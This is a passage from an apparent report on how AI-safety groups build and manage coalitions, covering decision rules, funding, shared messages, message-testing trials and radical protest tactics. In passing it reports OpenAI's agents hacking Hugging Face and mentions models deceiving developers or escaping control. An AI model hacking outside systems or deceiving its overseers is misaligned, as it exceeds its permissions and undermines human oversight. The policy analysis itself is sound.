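"Companies" is also too broad a category for a membership rule. An insurer or a hospital chain that buys AI systems may want strict testing, because it will pay if they fail. The Pro-Human AI Coalition seems to exclude the largest AI developers, since its slogan contrasts it with the lobbyists of "Big AI". Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes a membership that includes the technology and investment sectors. Such members could help with the coalition's plans to design safer AI systems and create demand for them, but some might also profit from those plans. A sensible rule would bar members from voting on any standard or policy that would favour their own products.

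### How to decide, and who speaks

Dwidar describes four common ways for a coalition to make decisions. It can require agreement from every member, two thirds of them or a simple majority, or it can let a delegate decide after checking that each partner could accept the result. She thinks a clear and consistent process matters more than which method a coalition picks.

The choice of decision rule still makes a large difference to how often a coalition can act. In the earlier example of ten organisations that each had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a text, the text would pass only about 11 per cent of the time under a unanimity rule, compared with 88 per cent under a two-thirds rule (at least seven members) and 97 per cent under a majority rule (at least six). But when a text passes by majority, about two members will have opposed it on average. A union whose leaders face re-election may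 not stay long in a coalition that issues statements in the union's name against its wishes.

The New Orleans meeting did not require unanimity. Nguyen reports that 94 per cent of those present approved the least popular position in the Declaration, so around five people did not. A unanimity rule would have removed that position, and perhaps others.

ORS Impact's companion review, *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), describes an "opt-in" arrangement that avoids much of this problem. A central body plans the strategy, and members decide which actions to join, so the coalition grows or shrinks with each action. An AI coalition might circulate a letter on incident reporting, give members five days to sign, and send it under the names of those who did. No one could use the coalition's own name unless every member agreed. The disadvantage is that outsiders can see who didn't sign. If a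 union signs the letter on incident reporting but not the next one, on outside audits, lobbyists for the AI companies will point this out to legislators.

Large coalitions usually leave most decisions to a steering committee. The Pro-Human AI Coalition's committee consists of FLI, Project Liberty, the research institute Mila, the philanthropic funder Omidyar Network and Ergo Impact. Five organisations can decide quickly, but none is a union, a church or a parents' group. Dwidar recommends rotating the leadership and giving partners equal roles on the bodies that make important decisions, so that the richest members do not dominate. ORS Impact similarly advises that the organisation doing the paperwork should not control the coalition.

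The ORS Impact reviews are more useful for ideas than as proof. For the review on success, staff used Perplexity and ChatGPT to find articles and another AI tool to summarise them, then checked the summaries themselves. The review covers 36 articles, many about local health projects. One study of 43 coalitions found that good leadership alone was enough for a strong start, but it measured how closely the coalitions followed a model programme, not whether they changed any policy. Several of the points about principles, steering committees and secretariats come from a blog post the Global Health Technologies Coalition wrote about itself.

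A coalition also has to decide who may speak for it. FLI alone signed the Declaration's preamble, so it could write that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity without asking a teachers' union to defend the claim. This also gave signatories some distance from FLI. Dawn reported in March 2026 that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse FLI of "doomerism" that would help China.

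FLI was less careful with names. It told journalists that the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, had signed, when the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The Verge had to publish a correction to Nguyen's article. A mistake like this can drive a partner out of a coalition, particularly if it puts a union's name beside Steve Bannon's. Organisers should get written confirmation of the exact name from someone with the authority to give it, and should ask whether a leader is signing for the organisation or only as an individual.

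### What a signature commits a member to

Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* "agree with the spirit" of its principles. They don't have to lobby for the principles, pay anything or oppose a bill that conflicts with them. Asking for so little probably helped to attract such a wide range of signatories. They could support the same principle for different reasons, which is known as an incompletely theorised agreement.

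Some of the principles are specific enough to become law, such as those calling for labels on AI-generated content and tests of whether a chatbot makes users more suicidal. Others are compatible with almost any policy, such as the principle that developers should concentrate on "solving real problems". None of the 33 covers whether federal law should override state AI laws, which was the main dispute in Congress that year. Two signatories could therefore have taken opposite sides on Trahan's bill without violating any principle they had signed.

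In a supplementary statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported the spirit of the principles, added eight policies of its own, including stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. Supplements like this let an organisation join without accepting every line, but they also make it harder for a legislator to know which lines the organisation would fight for.

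The Declaration was followed by campaigning, but not by a shared bill. FLI was already running "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The campaign group Ekō opened a public petition supporting *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, to be sent to lawmakers and company executives. On 15 September, the day the Pro-Human AI Coalition launched, FLI held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington to urge Congress to act faster. Participants included religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to WKNO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026).

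The speakers supported different measures. Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Sanders promoted a moratorium on data centres and a public fund to share out AI companies' wealth. Trahan presented her own bill as one small, correct decision in what should be a long series. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* concluded that people clearly wanted to take on the AI companies but that it was unclear what action would result.

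Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence eight days later. The Declaration may have encouraged them, but FLI had been calling for such a ban since October 2025, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that Sanders justified the bill by citing scientists' warnings. The resignation of Jacob Coxon and the hack of Hugging Face would explain the timing at least as well.

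The Pro-Human AI Coalition looks more demanding because it has five workstreams and people to run them, but its website's account of how it works sets out no duties for members. An organisation could presumably join for the work on campaign messages and ignore the other workstreams. One of these coordinates policy work in the states, in Congress and abroad, and another helps countries other than the United States and China to plan together. The other two cover the design of AI systems and markets. Members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Atlantic Council, AI Safety Asia and a research group at Oxford.

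In early December 2026 the Coalition was less than three months old, and its website described what its workstreams planned to do. Outsiders can judge it better once they see whether members lend it staff and publicly endorse specific proposals.

Organisers who want a firmer commitment than either project requires could have members promise to warn each other before publicly opposing a shared position, to lobby for it, or to refuse any separate deal. A ban on separate deals helps weaker partners most, since legislators could otherwise satisfy the stronger ones and ignore them. A group with a real chance of getting such a deal, as AI safety groups had in June 2026, gives up the most.

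### Who pays, and how a member leaves

FLI has more than 35 staff and could cover the cost of the Declaration on its own. This made signing easy, but it also left FLI to decide what would happen next. As a charity, FLI could not support candidates in the November elections, so signatories who wanted to test politicians against the principles had to do so outside FLI.

A standing coalition needs a regular income. ORS Impact warns that outside funding can pull a coalition away from its purpose or make members compete with it for the same donors. Membership fees reduce this risk, but a flat fee shuts out volunteers. If each member paid 0.5 per cent of its annual budget, a union with $50 million would pay $250,000 and a local group with $100,000 would pay $500. The union might then expect to get its way, so the coalition could cap any member's contribution at a fixed share of the total. It should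 also publish who pays. Members who depend on a funder for grants may find it hard to vote against that funder on a steering committee.

AI coalitions should expect departures, because each new bill can divide organisations that agreed on the last one. Neither ORS Impact review gives much guidance on how members should leave. A departing member and its former partners may argue about whether its name stays on old statements, who keeps a shared mailing list, and how soon it may campaign against the coalition's position. The coalition can settle these questions in a page of rules while its members are still on good terms.

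It also helps to give the coalition an end date. An alliance about preemption could expire with each two-year Congress unless its members renewed it. An organisation that had changed its mind could then leave by not renewing, without anyone having to announce a split. Signatories to a declaration that stays online indefinitely have to ask for their names to be removed.

### British groups without a common body

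British AI safety groups had almost none of this in 2025, when BlueDot Impact did its interviews. They coordinated through group chats, monthly meetings and occasional conversations, and most didn't know what other organisations were doing. One organisation could pay for an expensive poll on attitudes to AI while others ran public campaigns without knowing the results existed.

They also sometimes made incompatible requests of the government. One interviewee said this made officials think campaigners could not agree on what they wanted, which made it easier to do nothing. This is plausible, but it is one person's view of how officials think. The government also hoped AI would help the economy grow, so it might have delayed even if every group had asked for the same law.

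Better coordination would not have removed all of the disagreement. At the time, a British AI bill seemed likely in 2026. Some interviewees saw a rare chance to pass strong rules while ministers were worried about catastrophic risks. Others thought Britain could follow the code of practice under the EU's AI Act instead, or feared using up political goodwill on a weak law. A coalition that required unanimity would have had to stay silent about the bill, and one that decided by majority vote might have lost the members who were outvoted.

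Most interviewees agreed that it would help if more voters pressed the government to prioritise AI risk, even without asking for a specific law. That agreement is enough to form a working group, whose members could share their polling and show each other their requests before sending them to ministers. This would at least reveal which contradictions between the requests were accidental. Members would not need a common name, staff or a vote on the AI bill. BlueDot Impact's author knew of no organised effort of this kind in Britain, and invited corrections from anyone who did.

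## Handling disagreement and deciding what to say

British groups could agree that more voters should press the government about AI even if they didn't agree on a law. Most AI coalitions depend on a similar partial agreement. A group that fears extinction and a group that fights discrimination can both want outsiders to test companies' models, and neither has to persuade the other to share its concern. They have trouble working together if a new proposal addresses only one of their concerns, or if they discover that they never wanted the same thing.

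### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In an incompletely theorised agreement, people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The idea comes from constitutional law, where judges with different philosophies can support the same ruling. Stix and Maas (2021) applied it to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They saw researchers splitting into those who studied the harms AI was already causing and those who studied the dangers of much more powerful systems. If the two groups quarrelled in public, officials might treat them as rival interest groups instead of as experts.

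Stix and Maas give two conditions for using such an agreement. First, the disagreement must be intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. Second, the members must share a practical problem that needs urgent action. They admit that both conditions require judgement. For example, someone who thinks AI policy can wait ten years has no reason to set the disagreement aside now.

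Stix and Maas suggest four subjects where the conditions might hold. The first is caution about publishing research that people could misuse. Some researchers worry that criminals would exploit it, and others that openness will eventually help somebody build a dangerous advanced system. The second is limits on surveillance and manipulation. Some people want these limits because companies and governments already steer what citizens do, and others because a future generation might use such tools to lock in its own values permanently. The other two are measures against disinformation and international rules on military AI. FLI had already been working on military AI with activists and lawyers who had more immediate concerns.

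The historical evidence Stix and Maas give is mixed. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a good precedent, because its drafters agreed on a list of rights without sharing a theory of where rights come from. Stix and Maas also cite the scientists who campaigned against missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. But those scientists shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked and taught it to officials, so their success is evidence for unity and provides little evidence about whether people can win while disagreeing about the reasons.

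The main weakness of these agreements is that they can break when circumstances change. Members who have never compared their reasons may not know where their agreement stops. Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* describes a dispute in Uruguay, where campaigners went to court in 2022 to find out what Google was planning and learned that its data centre would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google then made the project smaller, dropped water cooling, and went ahead. People who had objected because of the water got most of what they wanted. Anyone who had joined them to slow down AI would then have lost those allies.

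Campaigners in Ireland wanted parliament to pass a moratorium on data centres, but it was the electricity grid operator that imposed a pause in 2021, because it feared blackouts around Dublin. When the pause lapsed in December 2025, the campaigners had no law to defend. In the United States, the Trahan-Obernolte draft strained the alliance against the moratorium on state AI laws, because it offered rules on catastrophic risk at the expense of laws that some members valued.

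Stix and Maas describe two more weaknesses. An early agreement on one policy may end a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer a better one. Members may also agree on a principle so vague that it commits nobody to anything, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas recommend tying each agreement to a specific measure, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Members could also write down which events would reopen the discussion, such as a company making an offer that satisfies only some of them.

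### Alliances held together by a word

The members of a conflationary alliance agree on a word but mean different things by it. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, coined the term in 2023 in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*. Between 2008 and 2018, Critch had interviewed about thirty people, mostly academics, about what they meant by consciousness, usually for at least an hour each. Critch lists 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake and the sense of where one's body is. More than 80 per cent of the interviewees seemed surprised by the others' answers. Nearly all the interviewees valued whatever they meant by consciousness, so they could easily agree that conscious beings deserve protection.

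Critch argues that such an alliance grows because people mean different things by the same word. The more meanings people attach to the word, the more of them will defend it. A clear definition would divide them into smaller groups, so alliances that avoid definitions tend to last longer, whether their members do this deliberately or out of habit. Critch reported the interviews from memory, and one reader thought they were better evidence that meanings vary than that an alliance exists. Critch also suggested, without arguing the point, that "safety", "alignment", "fairness" and "justice" might work the same way.

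Coalition members may mean different things by "safety." In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that using the word only for extinction risk implies that biased policing software is not a safety problem for the people it harms. A parent may use it to mean that a chatbot doesn't encourage self-harm. All of these people could sign a letter calling for AI safety legislation but want different bills.

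A march in London in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of alliance apart. PauseAI and Pull the Plug led about 300 people past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the marchers that people with very different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". If everyone meant the same thing by that, they had an incompletely theorised agreement. But PauseAI wants governments to stop companies from training the most powerful models. One marcher, a musician, suggested licences for legitimate uses of AI, and several others complained that people mostly use AI for frivolous things like memes. A government could ban every frivolous use without slowing the training of powerful models.

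Organisers can check whether members want the same thing by asking each one separately what companies would no longer be allowed to do if the campaign won. If the answers match, members' different reasons for supporting the campaign do little harm for now. If they don't, the alliance can still be useful for showing how many people are uneasy about AI, but it isn't ready to negotiate over a bill, because members will discover from the first draft that some of them wanted something else.

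Defining a term clearly can be worth losing some members of a coalition. In an online discussion, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one commenter approved of FLI's 2025 statement against superintelligence because they thought it would separate two groups that the term "AI safety" had put together, people who wanted to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, and people who did not. A smaller alliance that agrees on its goal can at least tell legislators what it wants.

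### AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety have criticised each other for years, which makes it harder for them to set aside their differing reasons. The quarrel became prominent in 2023, when ethics researchers objected that FLI's pause letter put speculative dangers ahead of harms that companies were already causing. Bristow and colleagues collected each side's complaints but warned that both camps are stereotypes and that many people fit neither.

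Critics from AI ethics say that predictions of catastrophe rest on little evidence and bad analogies, such as the comparison with nuclear weapons. They describe AI safety advocates as mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, who worry about extinction because few other harms from AI are likely to affect them. They also resent the field's success in attracting money, students and government attention. Some trace its ideas to eugenics.

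AI safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss concern about loss of control without giving reasons, and compare it to a religion or a fetish. They also say that the critics underestimate the technology. Some critics mocked language models as "spicy autocorrect", a description that looks less accurate now than it did then.

Bristow and colleagues find two serious differences behind the insults between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers think companies will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, or impossible. The two groups also tend to have different values. Safety researchers want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now. Yet both groups believe technology companies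 seldom take responsibility seriously, blame competition for making the companies careless, and support many of the same laws.

That is enough common ground for an agreement on policy, but some of the complaints are about how people have behaved, and a well-drafted bill doesn't resolve those. Researchers on discrimination who have heard safety advocates call their work a "pet issue" may refuse to sign a joint letter even if they like every clause. A safety group would probably do better to support a bill they back first.

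One of the complaints is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

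This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It answers only part of the complaint, because ethics researchers are also talking about funders, universities and regulators. If a foundation with a fixed budget pays for another study of loss of control, it has less to spend on discrimination, whatever the public thinks.

### Joining larger causes

*We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that people who disagree about the harms of AI should form broad coalitions, because the actions needed are broadly similar whether or not someone cares about existential risk. This argument for joining with people who worry about jobs, children or discrimination is convincing for measures such as independent testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which help to reveal a biased hiring system as well as a model that deceives its developer.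 It is less convincing for a pause in training the largest models, because a smaller model can still discriminate or replace a translator.

Potential allies also greatly outnumber AI safety groups. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder who is new to the field, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 American states that oppose data centres. It compares the 300 people at the London march with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition in a small Pennsylvania town and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but AI safety campaigners still have far fewer than 800 local groups.

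The same post argues that laws about narrow harms can grow in scope. After the death of Molly Russell, a British girl to whom Instagram had recommended harmful material, her father campaigned for children's safety online. The Online Safety Act that followed placed duties on platforms, gave a regulator the power to enforce them and has since come to cover AI chatbots. Opponents gathered more than half a million signatures for its repeal, but Parliament rejected the proposal and ministers strengthened the Act. The post concedes that nobody has shown that a law of this kind can grow to cover the most advanced AI. So far, the Act has dealt only with what people see and do online, which is far from testing whether a model can escape its developer's control.

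Opponents of broad alliances fear that more popular grievances will come to dominate these alliances, as Leicht predicted would happen to any mass movement on AI. Large allies are attractive because of their numbers, but if members vote on what to demand, those numbers could leave an AI safety group with a few hundred volunteers little influence over an alliance with hundreds of local groups. Another argument is that the most useful policies, such as an international pause, are so demanding that politicians will adopt them only if they understand why advanced AI is dangerous. On this view, allies who talk about water and wages bring crowds but don't help politicians understand the danger.

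Allies may also say things that a safety group believes are false. *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the Contentious Politics of AI Network's newsletter on opposition to AI, included a long item that spring on AI's possible "uselessness". A coalition can't easily tell a minister that AI is useless and also that it may soon escape human control. A few months later OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and anyone who had signed a joint statement calling AI useless would have had trouble defending it. Safety advocates face a similar complaint from ethics researchers, who accuse them of spreading an invented story about an AI that tried to eliminate its operator.

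The last objection is that allies will trade away safety provisions first because they value them least. The logic is sound, but the American record so far gives it little support. California's bills lost safety provisions mainly under pressure from companies and the governor, and the audits in the Trahan-Obernolte draft survived the alliance's campaign against the draft.

Neither side has followed a set of coalitions over several years to see whose demands survived. Supporters of broad alliances have good evidence about numbers, while their opponents rely mostly on reasoning and single cases. The opponents' warnings apply mainly to permanent alliances with a common programme, and much less to alliances that last for a single decision.

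### What moves people to act

Groups that want a larger public following also have to decide which danger to mention first. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to find out which of AI's harms would turn concern into action. It tested 11 arguments, on subjects including environmental damage, job losses, algorithmic bias, surveillance and human extinction. The lab registered its plans in advance. It measured how willing people were to act after reading about the harms, and gave them the chance to sign a real petition for AI regulation.

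Environmental damage did best. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports some of the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act:

| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction (lowest of the 11) | 14 |

Over a quarter of the participants signed the petition.

The index's top score is exactly 100, so it probably measures each argument against the most effective one. If so, the extinction argument was about a seventh as effective as the environmental one, but the scores don't show how many people either argument persuaded. The gap would matter a great deal if the best argument persuaded an extra 30 people in every hundred to act, but very little if it persuaded an extra two. The petition figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which arguments led people to sign.

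People do not necessarily act on what worries them most. Job losses are the harm people most often mention unprompted, according to the lab's own account in Truthout, but they scored well below environmental damage. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that the lab found the greatest concern about AI-enabled warfare. Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The lab assigned arguments at random but could not assign emotions, so the people who were readiest to act may have been quicker to get angry.

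Another test had a similar result for extinction but a different one for the environment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, that they find very rapid change hard to imagine, and that a story in which everyone dies leaves nobody to rescue. The two tests used different lists of messages, which may explain why their top messages differed. A campaign should therefore be more confident about which argument is weakest than about which is strongest.

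Social Change Lab has some stake in the result. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its request on Manifund for money to do this research, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's funders, and the Truthout article urges climate organisers and their funders to take notice of the findings. Random assignment and a registered plan made it harder for the lab to favour an answer. The lab also warned in its request that messages which work in a controlled setting may not mobilise people outside it.

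Both tests also took place before the hack of Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. PauseAI's surge of volunteers that week suggests that fear of losing control of AI can motivate some people when the issue is in the news. The extinction argument might score higher if the lab repeated the trial today.

The trial gives advocates good reason to start with a nearer harm when asking British strangers for a signature, but it doesn't show what persuades officials. A three-person ControlAI team talked to British parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than 100 of them to publicly support AI safety measures. The trial also ranked each argument on its own, so it doesn't show whether people who hear about water first and extinction second end up caring about both.

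The petition called for AI regulation, not a pause, and someone worried about water and someone worried about extinction can both support regulation. A safety group needs to know how many of its new supporters will back its own demand. Suppose, generously, that the index counts recruits, so that the environmental argument brings in 100 people for every 14 who come because of extinction, and that all 14 want a pause. The environmental argument would then produce more supporters of a pause only if over 14 per cent of its recruits came to want one. For the argument about jobs, the figure would be 14 ÷ 58, or about 24 per cent. A group can find its own figure by asking new volunteers what brought them in and, six months later, what they want.

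### One message or several messengers

Members of a coalition can all explain AI in the same way or each speak to their own supporters. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) is meant to help coalitions take the first approach across subjects such as schools, health care, housing and jobs. The institute wants campaigners to avoid two common stories, that AI is inevitable progress and that it is an autonomous force that threatens humanity. It prefers to stress that people make AI and that AI is part of existing structures of power.

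A common message is easier for the public to remember and gives opponents fewer contradictions to exploit. An AI safety group could accept much of this one, since the danger the group fears comes from companies' decisions. But its central concern is a system that acts on its own against people's wishes, which is very close to the second story on the list. If the group stops talking about that concern, legislators may never hear why a bill needs a shutdown requirement, and will see little reason to keep it when a company asks them to remove it.

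Organisations that speak separately can each give their real reasons. Humans First, which launched in early 2026, speaks to American conservatives, including the pastors who signed its letter to President Trump. Guardrails Action, a progressive group, can make a case about corporate power and workers' rights that would put off some of those pastors. Both could ask for the same safety tests without having to defend each other's views on other issues.

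Bristow and colleagues call people who help opposing groups understand each other "surprising validators." A conservative pastor who asks for safety tests may help Republican voters understand AI safety advocates in a way that no AI researcher could. The pastor's support also makes it harder for one party to treat AI safety as the other's cause, a perception that *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes as fatal to cross-party coalitions.

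Separate messages also carry risks, because supporters of one group can easily see what another posts online, and a journalist can put the two side by side. Groups can safely give different reasons for their position, but not different facts or demands. If one messenger says a bill would stop the training of dangerous models and another says it would only require paperwork, both lose credibility.

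Members of a coalition can share a demand without sharing a message. Mueller found that crowds win more concessions when they agree on their demands, and protesters can do that while having different reasons for what they ask. A coalition could therefore agree on one page that sets out the demand and the facts behind it, and let each member write its own speeches. Nobody has compared this approach with a common message on AI. The Social Change Lab trial compared arguments, and a useful next step would be to test the same argument with different speakers.

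### Signs of drift

A coalition drifts when its demands or public message move away from what a member joined for, without anyone deciding they should. Each step may be sensible on its own. For example, the press officer might lead with child safety because journalists respond to it, and the next leaflet might leave out loss of control to save space. A year later, the coalition's lobbyist doesn't know which clauses deal with loss of control. The table lists some early signs of drift and what a safety group can do about each.

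| Warning sign | What may be happening | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Members give different answers about what a bill would require | A shared word is hiding a disagreement | Write down in plain language what companies would have to do, and have every member approve it before the next statement |
| Leaflets and speeches no longer mention the safety provisions | More popular concerns are taking over the message | Ask for one safety demand in every joint text, or publish separate material |
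| Negotiators offer to drop safety provisions first | Partners do not know what the provisions are for | Name in advance the two or three that nobody may trade without the group's consent |
| A partner repeats a false claim | Nobody is checking joint material | Send the partner a correction, keep the claim out of joint texts and disagree in public if it continues |
| An opponent offers to meet one member's complaint separately | That member may soon leave | Discuss the offer together, and plan how the campaign would continue without the member |
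| Nearly all new members come from one party or cause | The coalition is losing its breadth | Look for members elsewhere before the next vote on its demands |

Good demands change as the technology does, so a coalition can drop one without drifting, provided its members discussed new evidence and agreed to the change. If nobody can say when or why a demand disappeared, the coalition has drifted.

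A safety group can also measure the change by scoring the coalition's demands every few months with the same points it used to choose partners in the earlier state bill example. A fall from 66 points to 50 may be acceptable if the bill's chance of passing has risen from 30 per cent to 45, because the expected value rises from 19.8 points to 22.5. If the score has fallen and the chance of passing hasn't risen, the group should first ask its partners to restore what they dropped. If they refuse, it should leave before the coalition settles its final text, while it can still argue for the missing provisions under its own name.

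## Working alongside more radical groups

A safety group can leave a coalition that has drifted, but it can't choose who else campaigns against the same companies. In 2025 and 2026 those people included hunger strikers, activists who blocked office doors, and a man accused of throwing a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. The radical flank effect is how a movement's more extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. Haines explains in *Radical Flank Effects* that outsiders decide which groups count as radical by how legitimate they find each group's aims, language and tactics.

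A radical group might help a moderate one by making it look sensible by comparison, or harm it by making the whole cause look unreasonable. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect" for this influence, studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites the study as evidence that radical action increased support for moderates. But donors may have been responding to other events of those years. Activists also sometimes turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention, so the moderates' success can come before the radical action.

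### Radical demands and radical tactics

PauseAI's demand for a worldwide pause is radical, but the group forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrances of AI companies. Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says she "kicked them out" over their plans to break the law (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

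Pull the Plug's main demand, a binding citizens' assembly, is milder than either group's because an assembly would not by itself restrict any company. Its tactics are more confrontational than PauseAI's. In October 2026, Formosa Deportiva described four Pull the Plug members interrupting a technology industry dinner in London with banners and shouts, then posting the video on Instagram.

### What experiments have found

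*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 participants, designed to separate the effects of demands and tactics. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read about a campaign group with moderate or radical demands and moderate or radical tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

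The first experiment was about animal rights. The radical demand was to end all use of animals for food, and the moderate one was to improve factory farms. Activists with moderate tactics held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Those with radical tactics blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat lorries, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the second experiment, about climate change, the first group wanted to end fossil fuel use within a year or over 15 years. Activists with radical tactics damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

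Radical tactics by the first group made people like the second group more:

| Average rating of the moderate group | After reading about moderate tactics | After reading about radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (out of 7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (out of 100) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the group, climate (out of 100) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

These are small gains, of about a seventh of a standard deviation. If someone picked one person at random from each column, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54 per cent of the time. The radical groups themselves lost a lot of support. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by almost a full point, about four times what the moderate group gained.

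Radical demands had much less effect. In the climate experiment, they did not significantly change any rating of the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, they made people identify more with the moderate group but did not increase support for it. The experiments therefore give little support to the hope, sometimes held by campaigners, that a demand as large as a pause will make a testing law look like a reasonable compromise to the public. A legislator bargaining over a bill may think differently.

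Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to contrast. A group that lobbies and holds marches seemed less radical next to people who throw stones, and participants identified with it more. Republicans and Democrats reacted the same way. But participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easier to notice. In real life, someone might hear about a blockade in March and a safety bill in June, and remember only that both involved AI protesters. Simpson and colleagues also warn that the effect could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really one.

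Later studies disagree about the benefit to moderates. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth. Studying an actual protest is more realistic than running an experiment, but the results are harder to interpret because a United Nations climate summit took place the same month.

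In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people invented newspaper articles about two protests. Among 485 people in Britain who read about a dispute over sustainable catering at a university, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. The main result among 455 Americans who read about an anti-fracking movement was that the radicals lost support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports no gain for a moderate group, and found that extreme protests reduced people's willingness to join the climate movement and their support for policies such as a carbon tax.

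That last result matters most to a safety group, which could tolerate Stop AI being unpopular but not a fall in support for AI regulation. However, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and colleagues tested reactions to blockades and spray paint on 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. They found that extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for climate action. The safest conclusion is that radical tactics usually hurt the group that uses them, while a moderate group may gain a little or nothing.

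### Insulate Britain

In autumn 2021 a small British group called Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate all social housing by 2025 and all homes by 2030. The London Economic reports that within three weeks half of the public strongly opposed the protests and 73 per cent thought the protesters were hindering their own cause. In February 2022 the group announced that it had failed.

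Social Change Lab disagrees with that verdict. According to its research, the roadblocks made home insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups make progress and led to policy changes. Cathy Rogers, who worked on the lab's study of AI movements and is an author of the Just Stop Oil study, gave this example to Transformer. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* bases a similar argument on the order of events. The Labour Party added home insulation to its main policies in April 2022, and the Conservative government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme that November.

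The fund also helps finance the lab, and both have reasons to see a success. Energy prices are another obvious explanation for the government's spending on insulation. Household bills were about to rise by £693 a year, and charities and businesses, including the employers' federation CBI, were also asking for insulation. The protests probably helped to get insulation into the newspapers, but with bills rising that much, the government might have paid for it anyway.

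The protests also had a downside that opinion polls don't measure. Police made more than 850 arrests, and ministers responded by proposing tougher sentences for blocking motorways and powers to search protesters without suspicion, according to The Independent's *Could the policing bill stifle Insulate Britain and other disruptive climate protests?*. Such powers would also have affected people on lawful marches. A blockade by a more radical group could therefore hurt an AI safety group that relies on marches, even if it made that group look more reasonable.

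### Hunger strikes, threats and an attack

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and asked Dario Amodei to stop developing the most advanced AI. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. He made a narrower request, asking DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say that the company would release no more frontier models if its competitors also stopped (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*).

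Trazzi stopped after about a week and Reichstadter after 30 days. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the strikes attracted press coverage but that neither company responded. The strikes may have done more for the activists' own organising. Trazzi later helped organise the March 2026 march on Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Reichstadter took part.

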